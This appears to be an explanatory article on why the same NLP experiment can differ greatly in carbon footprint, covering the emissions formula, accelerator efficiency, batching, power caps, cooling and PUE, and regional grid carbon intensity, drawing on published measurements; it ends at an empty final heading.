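# Why the same NLP experiment can have very different carbon footprints: hardware, data centre location, grid carbon intensity and how they are measured

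## What the carbon footprint of an NLP experiment is and how it is calculated

The carbon footprint of a computing experiment is the greenhouse gas emitted as a result of running it. Most of that gas comes from the power stations that supply the electricity. Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that works on translation, question answering, conversation and other uses of human language. The NLP experiments with large footprints involve language models, which learn to predict text by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers called parameters. Two research groups can run the same NLP experiment with the same accuracy and still differ more than tenfold in emissions, because their chips, data centres or electricity grids differ, or because one group ran it at a time when the electricity was cleaner.

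### Experiments and units

Pretraining trains a language model from scratch on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. Querying, also called inference, means sending a finished model a prompt and getting text back.

NLP jobs use very different amounts of electricity. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the electricity used for Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter version took 303,950 kilowatt-hours (kWh), where 1 kWh is the electricity a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour. One round of fine-tuning it on instructions took 196 kWh. Google has reported a median of 0.24 watt-hours (0.00024 kWh) for a text prompt to its Gemini models. At that rate, the pretraining run used as much electricity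 as about 1.3 billion prompts.

Nearly all NLP experiments run on accelerators, processors that do many calculations in parallel. The common kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU) and the tensor processing unit (TPU), which Google designed for neural networks. Researchers often state the size of a job in GPU-hours, so 16 GPUs running for 24 hours make 384 GPU-hours.

Generating electricity releases methane and other gases besides carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e) puts them all on one scale. The US Environmental Protection Agency's official definition, in its entry *CO2e*, is the number of tons of carbon dioxide with the same global warming potential as one ton of another gas. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia (2023) note in *Counting Carbon*, a survey of 95 machine learning models, that methane is 28 times as potent as carbon dioxide over a century, so a gram of methane counts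 as 28 grams of CO2e.

### The formula

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, wrote the calculation in two steps:

energy (kWh) = hours × number of processors × average power per processor (watts) × PUE ÷ 1,000

emissions (g CO2e) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (g CO2e per kWh)

Researchers usually know how many processors an experiment used and for how many hours, but the calculated footprint also depends on whether idle time is counted. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* includes the energy used by all the hardware a job reserves, even any that stands unused.

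Average power is harder to determine. Ideally it comes from sensors that log the draw throughout the run, since a chip's draw can vary greatly between jobs. Morrison and colleagues recorded 620 to 649 watts per GPU during pretraining. During reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model is trained on problems with checkable answers, some GPUs of the same type averaged only 130 to 220 watts because they spent about three quarters of the time waiting for other GPUs to generate text.

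Without sensor readings, people estimate a chip's power draw from its thermal design power (TDP), which is listed on its specification sheet. SemiAnalysis' *Thermal design power* defines TDP as the maximum sustained power that a chip is designed to run at and that its cooling must carry away. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia used TDP throughout their survey and consider it a fair approximation for many chips, but it can be higher or lower than the measured power. In the measurements that Patterson and colleagues collected, a TPU with a TDP of 450 watts averaged 310 watts while training Google's T5 language model, and a GPU with a TDP of 300 watts averaged 330 watts while training OpenAI's GPT-3. Both averages include the memory, fans, network interface and host processor that serve the accelerator, while TDP covers only the chip.

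Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the electricity use of a whole data centre divided by the electricity use of its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers takes another 0.2 for cooling, power conversion and lighting. The current international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2026), defines the ratio over 12 continuous months, so a PUE applied to a job of a few days is an annual average. Computing equipment includes servers, storage and network gear, but many published estimates have multiplied only the GPU's own reading by PUE, which leaves out the rest of the server. Morrison and colleagues account for it by multiplying GPU power by 1.74 before they apply their data centre's PUE of 1.2. The 1.74 is a general estimate from the research group Epoch AI, not a reading from their own servers,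 but an estimate that leaves out the rest of the server is surely too low.

Carbon intensity is the grams of CO2e that a grid emits for each kilowatt-hour it delivers. It depends on which power stations are running. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia found an average of 512 g/kWh for the models in their survey that ran mainly on coal power and 101 g/kWh for those that ran mainly on hydroelectricity. The figure varies from hour to hour with wind, sunshine and demand, but most calculations use a yearly or monthly average.

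Both steps concern operational emissions, the ones that come from electricity. A fuller account adds a third term for embodied emissions, a share of what it took to make and dispose of the hardware:

total = energy × carbon intensity + embodied emissions of the hardware × share of its working life that the experiment takes up

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a language model on eight GPUs for 36 hours. Each GPU and its share of the server together draw 300 watts on average.

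The computing equipment uses 8 × 0.3 kW × 36 h = 86.4 kWh. The data centre's PUE of 1.2 brings the total to 103.7 kWh. On a grid with a carbon intensity of 50 g/kWh, the run emits about 5.2 kg of CO2e. On a grid at 600 g/kWh, the same run emits about 62 kg, twelve times as much.

| Term | Value in the example | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 36 | The processor and the software |
| Number of processors | 8 | The processor and the researcher's choice |
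| Average power | 300 W | The processor and how hard the job works it |
| PUE | 1.2 | The building, its cooling and the weather |
| Carbon intensity | 50 or 600 g/kWh | The grid, the hour and the season |
| Embodied share | left out | The hardware and its length of service |

A PUE of 1.2 is good but not exceptional. In Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), the average across the operators surveyed is 1.52, or 1.36 when weighted by site size, and new large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. The 300-watt figure matters more, because if it had covered only the GPU and not the rest of the server, the factor of 1.74 would have raised the energy from 103.7 to 180 kWh.

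The same calculation works at any scale. *Position* (2026), a paper on the cumulative footprint of open-source models, uses it to estimate 11,520 tonnes of CO2e for OpenAI's GPT-4, based on 25,000 processors running at 400 watts for 2,400 hours, a PUE of 1.2 and 400 g/kWh. These inputs are outside estimates, and the result can be no more accurate than they are. Where developers publish their own total, the calculation can be checked against it. *Made in Hungary* (2026), a comparison of Hungarian language models, calculates 1,244.6 kg for a model called RACKA, 3.5% less than the 1,290 kg its developers reported. The published details were therefore enough to redo the calculation, though an error in them would affect both figures and go unnoticed.

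### What stays fixed

Comparing carbon footprints makes sense only if the experiment stays the same. For training, that means the same model, data and target accuracy, and for querying, the same model answering the same prompts. Running time can differ, since a faster chip finishes sooner. Patterson and colleagues made such a comparison with the larger version of the original Transformer, a translation model. Training it to the target accuracy took 1.61 × 10^19 arithmetic operations on either type of chip, but it took 3.5 days on eight P100 GPUs and 0.81 days on eight second-generation TPUs. They also tested the Evolved Transformer, a newer design that reached the same accuracy with about a third fewer operations. That saving comes from changing the model, so by this definition training the Evolved Transformer counts as a different experiment.

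### The footprint of a query

The formula is harder to apply to a single query, because one accelerator serves many users at once. The simplest method, described in the review *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), divides the whole service's emissions over some period by the number of requests. Outsiders without access to the provider's meters have to estimate the figure from the text itself. In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) multiply the number of input and output tokens (word fragments) by the time the hardware needs for each, then by power and PUE. They also apply a factor of 1.31 to cover network equipment, spare machines and uneven demand through the day.

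They also warn against treating one query as typical. Google's 0.24 Wh and Microsoft Research's 0.31 Wh are medians, while the 0.34 Wh that OpenAI's chief executive gave for ChatGPT is an average. In their model of Australian universities, the most demanding 10% of requests use about 60% of the electricity, and one prompt can trigger several model calls that the user doesn't see. Multiplying a median by the number of prompts therefore understates present-day use by a factor of about 3.4. The exact factor deserves little weight because it comes from a simulation with assumed workloads, but some underestimate is hard to avoid, since the median lies well below the mean when a few requests are very long.

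### Where the question came from

NLP researchers began to count carbon after Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the energy use and carbon emissions of training several well-known models. Because they could not afford to train each model to the end, they ran the published code for at most a day, nearly always on a single Titan X GPU, and repeatedly sampled the power draw of the GPU, processor and memory. They then scaled up the measured power using the training times and chip counts in the original papers, and multiplied the result by a PUE of 1.58, the global average for 2018.

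"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" estimated that training BERT, a Google language model from 2018, used 1,507 kWh. This extrapolation may be inaccurate because it combined the training time of a run on 64 V100 GPUs with the power draw of a different chip. The paper gave no footprint for models whose published training had run on TPUs, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, because no public figures for TPU power existed.

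"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" converted energy into emissions using the US average of 0.954 pounds of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, or about 433 g/kWh. This gave 1,438 pounds (652 kg) for BERT. The paper's best-known figure, 284 tonnes for an automated search over model designs, used the same conversion. Patterson and colleagues later found that figure 88 times too high. The paper used the US average because Amazon's cloud service, the most popular, drew on roughly the same mix of energy sources as the country as a whole. But a single average removed every difference of place and time from the results. The emissions estimates don't reflect the differences between national grids, although a table in the paper shows that coal supplied 65% of China's electricity and 27% of America's. On the two grids of the invented example, at 50 and 600 g/kWh, BERT's 1,507 kWh would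 have produced 75 kg or 904 kg.

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2020) kept the energy figures from their paper of a year earlier but halved the factor that converts energy to emissions, because Amazon now reported 50% renewable electricity. BERT's estimated footprint fell from 652 kg to 326 kg as a result. Halving the factor was a rough adjustment, because the US average it was based on already included 17% renewable power. If the other half of Amazon's supply resembled the non-renewable part of the US mix, the factor should have dropped to about 0.57 pounds per kilowatt-hour, not 0.477. Strubell and colleagues added that the footprint "varies widely based on geographic location", and they urged researchers to use a new online calculator by Lacoste and colleagues that takes the location of the cloud data centre into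 account.

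## How processors and data centres change the energy an experiment uses

The same training run takes about as many arithmetic operations on one chip as on another, but the electricity behind each operation varies with the chip, how busy the chip is, the rest of the server and the building. A chip's efficiency is the number of operations it performs per joule, which is its speed in operations per second divided by its power in watts (one watt is one joule per second). Since a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, the formula from the previous section becomes

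energy (kWh) = operations ÷ operations per joule ÷ 3,600,000 × PUE

Running twice as many chips for half as long uses the same energy if each chip keeps its speed, but in practice chips often slow down when more of them share the work.

### One Transformer on two kinds of chip

Patterson and colleagues applied this to the larger version of the original Transformer, the translation model whose training times appear above. They compared eight Nvidia P100 GPUs in an average American data centre with eight of Google's TPU v2 chips in its Iowa data centre. Because the average data centre is hypothetical, they calculated the GPUs' total energy use by multiplying measured power and time by an average PUE.

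| | Eight P100s, average US data centre | Eight TPU v2s, Google's Iowa data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Measured speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | 6.7 | 28.8 |
| Average power per chip, with its share of the server | 296 W | 229 W |
| Operations per joule | 23 billion | 126 billion |
| Energy used by the computers | 199 kWh | 36 kWh |
| PUE | 1.59 | 1.11 |
| Total energy | 316 kWh | 40 kWh |

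The total falls by a factor of about eight, and the processor accounts for most of that. Moving the P100s to the Iowa building would have cut the total from 316 to 221 kWh, a factor of 1.4. Replacing them with TPUs in the same building cuts it from 221 to 40 kWh, a factor of 5.6. The TPU gains this much because it is 4.3 times faster and also draws 1.3 times less power. The two chips are contemporaries, so age doesn't explain the gap. Google designed the TPU for the matrix multiplications that fill neural network training, while the P100 is a more general processor. (The paper's headline saving of 57 times also includes a newer model and cleaner electricity.)

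### Rated and measured efficiency

Estimating operations per joule from a specification sheet, by dividing peak speed by TDP, can rank processors in the wrong order. Nvidia's V100 and Google's TPU v3 have almost equal peak speeds, at 125 and 123 trillion operations per second, but the V100's TDP is 300 watts and the TPU's is 450. By this estimate the V100 is 1.5 times as efficient, but in the training runs that Patterson and colleagues collected, the TPU v3 was twice as efficient.

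Peak speed and TDP are both unreliable guides to the energy a chip uses in training. The V100 reached only 20% of its peak speed while training GPT-3, against 28% to 39% for the TPU v3 on four Google models. The power readings given earlier for T5 and GPT-3 fall on opposite sides of TDP because Nvidia's chips raise their clock speed when they have power to spare, and TPUs of that period had no such mechanism. The V100s and TPUs were training different models, and most of the people who made the comparison worked for Google. But the threefold change between rated and measured efficiency is too large to be explained by the choice of models alone.

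Manufacturers still mostly publish rated figures. In *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) report that peak performance per rated watt rose about 30-fold between the TPU v2 of 2017 and the Ironwood chip of 2025. They note that this isn't measured performance on real work. It also counts Ironwood's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which the TPU v2 didn't have. With 16-bit arithmetic on both chips, the numbers in their paper give a gain of about 15-fold. The rated gain from TPU v2 to TPU v3 is 1.8-fold, but Patterson and colleagues found that a real job, the Transformer, used about 1.4 times as much energy on the older chip as on the newer one.

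### Why a busy chip uses less energy per operation

Chips fall short of their rated efficiency largely because they are idle part of the time. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, divide a GPU's power into static power, which it draws whenever it is on, and dynamic power, which rises with the work it does. If a job keeps only 60% of the GPU's computing units busy, the GPU still draws its full static power for the whole run, so it uses more static energy per operation. Latif, Shafique and colleagues (2025), in *Cooling Matters*, measured 2.17 kW from an idle air-cooled server with eight H100 GPUs, 27% of the 8.16 kW it drew in a stress test.

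Processors often have to wait for memory. To produce each new token, a language model has to read its parameters from the GPU's memory, and with a single user the GPU finishes the arithmetic long before the next parameters arrive. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, ran models of about 4 billion parameters on an H200, a GPU with a TDP of 700 watts. The GPU drew between 150 and 215 watts while generating text for one request.

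Batching processes many requests together, so they share each read of the model's parameters. Ma and colleagues found that going from one request at a time to 32 cut the energy per token more than twentyfold. Chung and colleagues, who tested 46 models under conditions closer to a commercial service, found a three- to fivefold gain from larger batches. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, found a 3.2-fold gain when they raised the load on a server with two of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs from 1 request per second to 16. The server's power rose only from 1,185 to 1,375 watts, while its output rose from 401 to 1,494 tokens per second. The three results differ mainly because the comparisons start from different batch sizes. At 1 request per second, Luo's server was already handling several requests at once, so it had already made the largest savings.

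Larger batches save energy only up to a point. Pronk and Zhao (2025), in *Benchmarking Energy Efficiency of Large Language Models Using vLLM*, sent between 5 and 5,000 simultaneous requests to a desktop computer with two RTX 3090 GPUs. Energy per request fell until about 100 requests and then levelled off. Larger batches also make each user wait longer and need enough memory to hold every conversation in progress. When memory limits the batch size, adding chips can reduce the energy per token. Chung and colleagues found that one H100 could serve OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B model to at most 64 requests at a time. Two H100s could serve up to 2,048, and their lowest energy per token was 68% below that of one. Where memory wasn't the limit, adding GPUs at the same batch size nearly always raised the energy, because the chips spent time communicating and each had less to do.

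The software that schedules the work also affects energy use. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) compared four programs for running language models on the same server with four H100s. vLLM and TensorRT-LLM used 25% to 40% less energy per token than the widely used Transformers library. A report that names the chip and the model but not the serving software therefore omits a factor that can change energy use by that much.

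### The same language model on newer accelerators

Nvidia's data centre GPUs of the past decade are, from oldest to newest, the P100, V100, A100, H100, H200 and B200. Chung and colleagues ran the same language models on the H100 and the B200, using the setting on each chip that took the least energy within the same response time limit. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. Its energy use ranged from 82% less than the H100's to 53% more. The H100 tended to use less energy when responses had to be fast. Several H100s sharing a model could then meet the limit with large batches, while a single B200 could meet it only with a small batch that left much of the chip unused.

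The H100 and H200 use the same generation of computing cores and differ mainly in memory. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that small Llama models used 16% to 39% less energy per token on the H200 than on the H100. For the 3-billion-parameter model serving one request at a time, energy use fell from 6.7 to 4.1 joules per token. The saving was smallest with a batch of 16, when both chips were busier.

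Faster memory uses more power, however. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) compared the H100 and H200 under a series of power limits. The H200 was more efficient at work that depends on reading memory, but the H100 was slightly better at pure arithmetic because the H200's memory left less power for its computing cores. On a Transformer-based image model, the H100 was faster at low power limits, the H200 was faster at high ones, and they were about equal at 400 watts. Power use also varied between chips of the same model, with one H200's memory consistently drawing about 10% more power than the others'.

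Newer chips usually use less energy for language models, but the saving isn't a constant that can be put into the formula. Energy use varies even more among the mixed machines of a university laboratory. In *Green Recommender Systems*, Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same experiments on laptops, desktops and workstations, metered each computer at the wall socket, and found that the footprint varied by a factor of up to 10. The factor may be different for language models, since these experiments used recommender systems, which suggest films or products.

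### Power caps and clock speeds

Users can also change the efficiency of a chip they already have. A power cap is a software limit on the watts a GPU may draw. It can save energy because, near a chip's top speed, power rises faster than speed. If the cap is too low, the job runs so much longer that the extra energy from static power cancels the saving.

McDonald, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Great Power, Great Responsibility*, trained BERT on between 2 and more than 400 V100 GPUs, each with a default limit of 250 watts. Capping the chips at 150 watts cut energy use by 13.7% on average and lengthened training by 6.8%, while a 100-watt cap lengthened it by 31.4%. The cap changes only how fast the chip works, so runs with the same data and starting values produce the same model and differ only in time and energy. When a trained BERT answered queries, the 150-watt cap saved more energy (24.2%)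 but added more time (22.7%). On Nvidia's smaller T4 chip, the default limit was already the best setting.

*Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) reviews similar results for later models. In one study it covers, capping the GPUs cut the energy use of a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model by 22% to 24% and slowed it by 5% to 8%.

Power caps often have no effect on the newest chips. Ma and colleagues tested five caps between 280 and 700 watts on an H200, but the chip drew no more than 215 watts while generating text for one user, so it never reached any of them. Locking the computing cores at a lower clock speed did save energy, by 20% to 32% for answers of up to about 4,000 tokens. It cost almost no speed because the cores were waiting for memory anyway. With large batches and very long answers, the chip drew enough power for caps to take effect, and the 280-watt cap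 cut the speed of some models by up to 44%.

Luo and colleagues found that lowering a GPU's power cap can slow it abruptly rather than gradually. Their GPUs solved mathematics problems one at a time at the same speed under caps of 400, 500 and 600 watts. At 300 watts, the speed fell to a third and the energy per token rose to 2.5 times that at 400 watts. Yet when the same server was answering 4 requests per second, 300 watts was the best setting, though only by 4%. Researchers therefore can't rely on a cap that worked for BERT on a V100 when they run a new model on a new chip, and have to test the cap on the job itself.

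### The rest of the server

An accelerator needs a host processor to feed it data, along with memory, fans and a power supply. In *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues (2022) used sensors to measure how an ordinary server with one Titan X GPU and two Intel processors divided its power while training the base version of BERT for 12 hours. The GPU averaged 187 of 252 watts, or 74%. The two processors used 32 watts and the memory another 32.

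Those 252 watts cover only the parts with sensors, leaving out fans, storage, the motherboard and power supply losses, so 74% overstates the GPU's share of the whole machine. Luo and colleagues also measured the complete server, which drew 1,406 watts during a coding task. The two GPUs took 56% of this, the processors 24% and the memory 1%, while the remaining 19% went to fans, power conversion and smaller parts. Counting only the components that Dodge and colleagues included, the GPUs' share would be 69%, close to the 74% for BERT. Most of the apparent change since 2022 therefore comes from measuring more of the server rather than from changes in hardware.

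The coding task, in which a model ran as an agent, also shows why measuring only the GPUs isn't enough. While the agent ran commands and tests, GPU power fell from about 800 watts to 150, but the CPUs kept working and kept the server's total power high. Estimating the server's energy by multiplying GPU energy by a fixed factor assumes that the two rise and fall together, which they didn't in this task.

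The fixed factor is reasonably accurate for steady work. Luo's shares of 55% to 59% correspond to factors of 1.7 to 1.8, close to the 1.74 that Morrison and colleagues used for Olmo 3. The factor was 1.70 on Latif's air-cooled H100 server while it fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On a liquid-cooled server doing the same job it was only 1.42, so using 1.74 there would overstate the energy by more than a fifth.

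### Google's account of one prompt

A commercial service also uses energy to keep machines ready for a surge in demand. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a median Gemini text prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours, and breaks that figure down using power readings from Google's own machines in May 2025.

| Part of the service | Energy per median prompt | Share |
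|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

Elsworth and colleagues then repeated the calculation the way most benchmarks do, counting only the active accelerators in the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt, to imitate a test on a fully loaded machine. The result was 0.10 Wh per prompt, so the full count of 0.24 Wh is 2.4 times higher. Going from the best data centres to the whole fleet raises the accelerators' energy from 0.10 to 0.14 Wh, because the average machine is less busy. Adding everything around the accelerators raises the total to 0.24 Wh, a further factor of 1.7.

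The breakdown is the best public evidence on a working service, but it leaves out the network and the user's own device. Its "median" is also unusual. Google ranked its models by average energy per prompt, found the model that handled the middle prompt, and reported that model's average. The figure therefore includes long prompts to that model, but models that use more energy per prompt barely affect it.

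Benchmarks from outside companies differ even more. Elsworth and colleagues compared two published measurements of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, one equivalent to about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour and the other to about 3,600. The sixfold gap comes from different assumptions about batching and which equipment to include.

### Cooling and PUE

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Air-cooled servers blow the heat out with their own fans, while liquid-cooled ones carry it away in coolant that runs over the chips. Latif and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on two servers with eight H100s each, one cooled by air and one by liquid. The liquid-cooled server drew 1.1 to 1.2 kW less for every model and finished in almost the same time. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its energy use works out at 3.4 kWh, 20% less than the air-cooled server's 4.3 kWh.

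Only about 150 watts of the difference came from the GPUs, which run slightly more efficiently when cool. The rest came from other parts of the server, mainly the fans. The liquid-cooled server had four fans and the other had eight. But the host processors also differed, with 48 cores in the liquid-cooled server and 64 in the other, so cooling may not account for all of the saving. The liquid-cooled GPUs were 17% faster in a stress test, but at most 1% faster in real fine-tuning, which put less load on them.

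PUE misses much of this saving because the fans inside a server count as computing equipment, as Latif and colleagues point out. Suppose the air-cooled server draws 6.2 kW in a building with a PUE of 1.2, so the building adds 1.24 kW, for a total of 7.44 kW. If the liquid-cooled server draws 5.0 kW and the building still adds 1.24 kW, the total drops by 16% to 6.24 kW, but the PUE worsens to 1.25. PUE is therefore safe for scaling up a server's measured energy but poor for comparing buildings whose servers use different cooling.

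A data centre's PUE also changes with the weather. In 2020, McDonald and colleagues' data centre averaged a PUE of 1.05 in January and 1.49 in July, so the same job needed 42% more electricity in July. Using an annual average would have given the wrong figure for both months.

The average data centre's PUE has fallen slowly, from 1.59 in 2020 to Uptime Institute's figure of 1.52 for 2026. Google reported 1.09 across its fleet in 2025, so moving a job from an average data centre to one of Google's still cuts its energy use by a factor of about 1.4, as it did for the Transformer. Some of the lowest figures require more water. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a survey of the twenty largest data centre operators, notes that a data centre can often lower its PUE by using more water on site.

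## How the region where an experiment runs changes its emissions

Carbon intensity, the last factor in the footprint formula, usually varies more than the efficiency of chips or buildings. In 2025 Poland's carbon intensity was about 21 times France's, so a run that emitted 1 kg of CO2e in a French data centre would have emitted about 21 kg in an identical Polish one.

### Why grids differ

A grid's carbon intensity is the average of its power stations' emissions per kilowatt-hour, weighted by how much electricity each kind supplies. Wegmeth and colleagues reproduce the following estimates from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research. These estimates cover each power station's whole life, including construction and fuel supply.

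| Source of electricity | Median (g CO2e/kWh) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 820 | 740–910 |
| Gas (combined cycle) | 490 | 410–650 |
| Solar farms | 38 | 18–180 |
| Hydroelectricity | 24 | 1–220 |
| Nuclear | 12 | 3.7–110 |
| Onshore wind | 11 | 7–56 |

Coal emits about 70 times as much carbon per unit of electricity as nuclear or wind, so the share of coal explains much of the difference in carbon intensity between countries. Coal supplied 33.0% of the world's electricity in 2025 and renewables 33.8%, according to *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the energy think tank Ember. Wind and solar supplied 22% of China's electricity, more than the 20% average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but China's carbon intensity is above the world average because coal supplies most of the rest.

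Emissions also depend on the quality of the power stations. Poland generated 54% of its electricity from coal in 2025, 15% from gas, 15% from wind and 13% from solar. The medians in the table imply about 520 g/kWh for that mix, but the actual figure was 713 g/kWh, according to the *Electricity Grid Review 2025* from Electricity Maps, a company that tracks grids hour by hour. Poland's coal stations probably emit more than the median because many are old or burn lignite, a low-grade coal.

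Countries also trade electricity, so the mix they generate differs from the mix they use. Electricity Maps traces imports back to the country that generated them, which lowers Poland's carbon intensity from 713 to 677 g/kWh. Poland imported only about 6% more electricity than it exported, but it imported 14.6 billion kWh from Sweden with an average carbon intensity of 24 g/kWh and exported 6.7 billion kWh to Czechia at 453 g/kWh. Electricity Maps calculates that imports lowered Germany's carbon intensity by 27 g/kWh. Germany closed its last nuclear stations in 2023, but nuclear power imported from France still supplied 3.9% of the electricity it used from January to November 2025, according to Electricity Maps' *Germany Electricity Grid*.

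### Current carbon intensities

The next table applies 2025 grid carbon intensities to the 103.7 kWh fine-tuning run from the first section. The averages for the world and for large regions come from the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Electricity 2026* (2026). The French and Polish figures, which include imported electricity, come from Electricity Maps.

| Place | Carbon intensity in 2025 (g/kWh) | Emissions of the 103.7 kWh run |
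|---|---|---|
| France | 32 | 3.3 kg |
| European Union | 170 | 18 kg |
| World | 435 | 45 kg |
| China | 530 | 55 kg |
| Southeast Asia | 640 | 66 kg |
| Poland | 677 | 70 kg |
| India | 695 | 72 kg |

The sources differ in which emissions they count. The IEA counts only carbon dioxide, while Electricity Maps also counts other greenhouse gases. For electricity generated in France, Electricity Maps gives 29.6 g/kWh and the French grid operator, RTE, gives 19.6, probably because RTE counts only what power stations release as they run, while Electricity Maps adds the emissions from building them and producing their fuel. Using the Electricity Maps figure instead of RTE's raises the footprint of an experiment run in France by about half. The same 10 g/kWh would add less than 2% to the footprint of an experiment run in Poland, where the grid is much more carbon-intensive.

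Cloud customers choose a region, a group of data centres in one area, and national averages can hide differences between regions. A May 2024 copy of Google Cloud's table lists 112 g/kWh for its region in Finland, 463 for Tokyo, 555 for Mumbai, 632 for Delhi and 738 for Warsaw. Differences within the United States can be larger than the one between Mumbai and Delhi. Patterson and colleagues reported that in 2020 Google trained one language model in North Carolina, where the grid emitted 201 g/kWh, and another in Georgia, where it emitted 403. In 2019 Google had trained T5 in Taiwan at 545 g/kWh, which produced 46.7 tonnes of CO2e. The same 85.7 megawatt-hours (MWh, thousands of kWh) would have produced about 17 tonnes at North Carolina's figure.

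The gap between regions may widen. The IEA expects grid carbon intensity to fall from 170 g/kWh in 2025 to 90 in 2030 in the European Union, and from 695 to 585 in India. The same run would then emit 6.5 times as much in India as in the EU, up from 4.1 times in 2025. Grids don't always get cleaner, though. Emissions from American power stations rose by 4.3% in 2025 because they burned more coal.

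### Eleven training runs in sixteen cloud regions

Dodge and colleagues compared cloud regions by combining measured power with detailed grid data. They trained 11 models and recorded how much electricity the GPUs used in every five-minute interval. Three of the runs were for language:

| Run | Hardware and time | GPU energy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a small version of BERT | 4 V100s, 6 hours | 3.1 kWh |
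| Pretraining a small version of BERT | 8 V100s, 36 hours | 37.3 kWh |
| Pretraining a 6.1-billion-parameter model, stopped at about 13% | 256 A100s, 8 days | 13,812 kWh |

The other eight were image models, from small networks that trained in under half an hour on one GPU to a model that took nine days on four GPUs.

Dodge and colleagues took each run's recorded electricity use and calculated what it would have emitted in 16 regions of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Nine of the regions were in North America, six in Europe and one in Australia. The grid data came from WattTime, a non-profit, and covered 2020 in five-minute steps. The figures were marginal, meaning they estimate the emissions caused by one additional kilowatt-hour rather than the grid's average.

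Pretraining BERT would have emitted about 7 kg in the cleanest region and 26 kg in the dirtiest. Emissions in each region changed little from month to month, so the region mattered much more than the time of year. Dodge and colleagues estimated that a complete run of the 6.1-billion-parameter model would use about 103,500 kWh and emit between 21 and 78 tonnes, depending on the region. Across all the experiments, emissions averaged 200 g/kWh in the cleanest region and 755 g/kWh in the dirtiest, about 3.8 times as much.

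The ratio is more reliable than the tonnages. The energy figures cover only the GPUs, so the tonnages would rise if they included the rest of the server and the building. With the factors Morrison and colleagues used for Olmo 3, 1.74 for the server and 1.2 for PUE, 21 to 78 tonnes becomes about 44 to 163. The ratio stays the same as long as servers and buildings are equally efficient in every region.

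### Why other comparisons find larger differences

Other comparisons give much wider ranges, mainly because they use average rather than marginal carbon intensity. Lacoste, Luccioni and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning*, matched the data centres of Google, Microsoft and Amazon to public figures for their local grids. In North America, carbon intensity ranged from 20 g/kWh in Quebec, which uses hydroelectricity, to 736.6 g/kWh in Iowa. At those intensities, the BERT run in Dodge's experiment would emit 0.7 kg in Quebec and 27 kg in Iowa, compared with Dodge's range of 7 to 26 kg. Marginal figures are rarely as low as 20 g/kWh because gas or coal stations often supply the additional electricity, even on clean grids. Dodge's comparison also left out Asia, Africa and South America because no marginal data were available for them.

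The Iowa figure is uncertain because it came from a compilation published in 2011, and the same paper gives 566.3 g/kWh for a Google site elsewhere in the state. Patterson and colleagues reported 478 g/kWh for the grid there in December 2020, but only 80 g/kWh after subtracting the wind power that Google had bought for the same hours. Iowa can therefore rank among the dirtiest or cleanest places in North America, depending on whether the calculation credits such purchases.

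*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) compares GPT-3 with GLaM, a larger and more accurate Google model that emitted 14 times less in training. GLaM used 2.8 times less energy, and the remaining factor of about 5 came from training it in Oklahoma at 88 g/kWh instead of the American average of 429 g/kWh. But the Oklahoma figure includes Google's own clean power purchases, so another company on the same grid could not assume the same saving.

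Wegmeth and colleagues ran their recommender-system experiments in Sweden and calculated the emissions with Ember's yearly averages, 45 g/kWh for Sweden and 535 g/kWh for Asia. Nobody ran the experiments in Asia, so the 12-fold difference in emissions is just the ratio of the two averages. The Asian average covers a whole continent, and the difference between Sweden and a particular Asian data centre could be much larger or smaller. Wegmeth and colleagues also estimated that the experiments behind all 269 full papers submitted to a 2023 conference emitted 782.5 tonnes at the world average of 481 g/kWh. In Sweden the total would have been 74 tonnes.

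### Where researchers have trained their models

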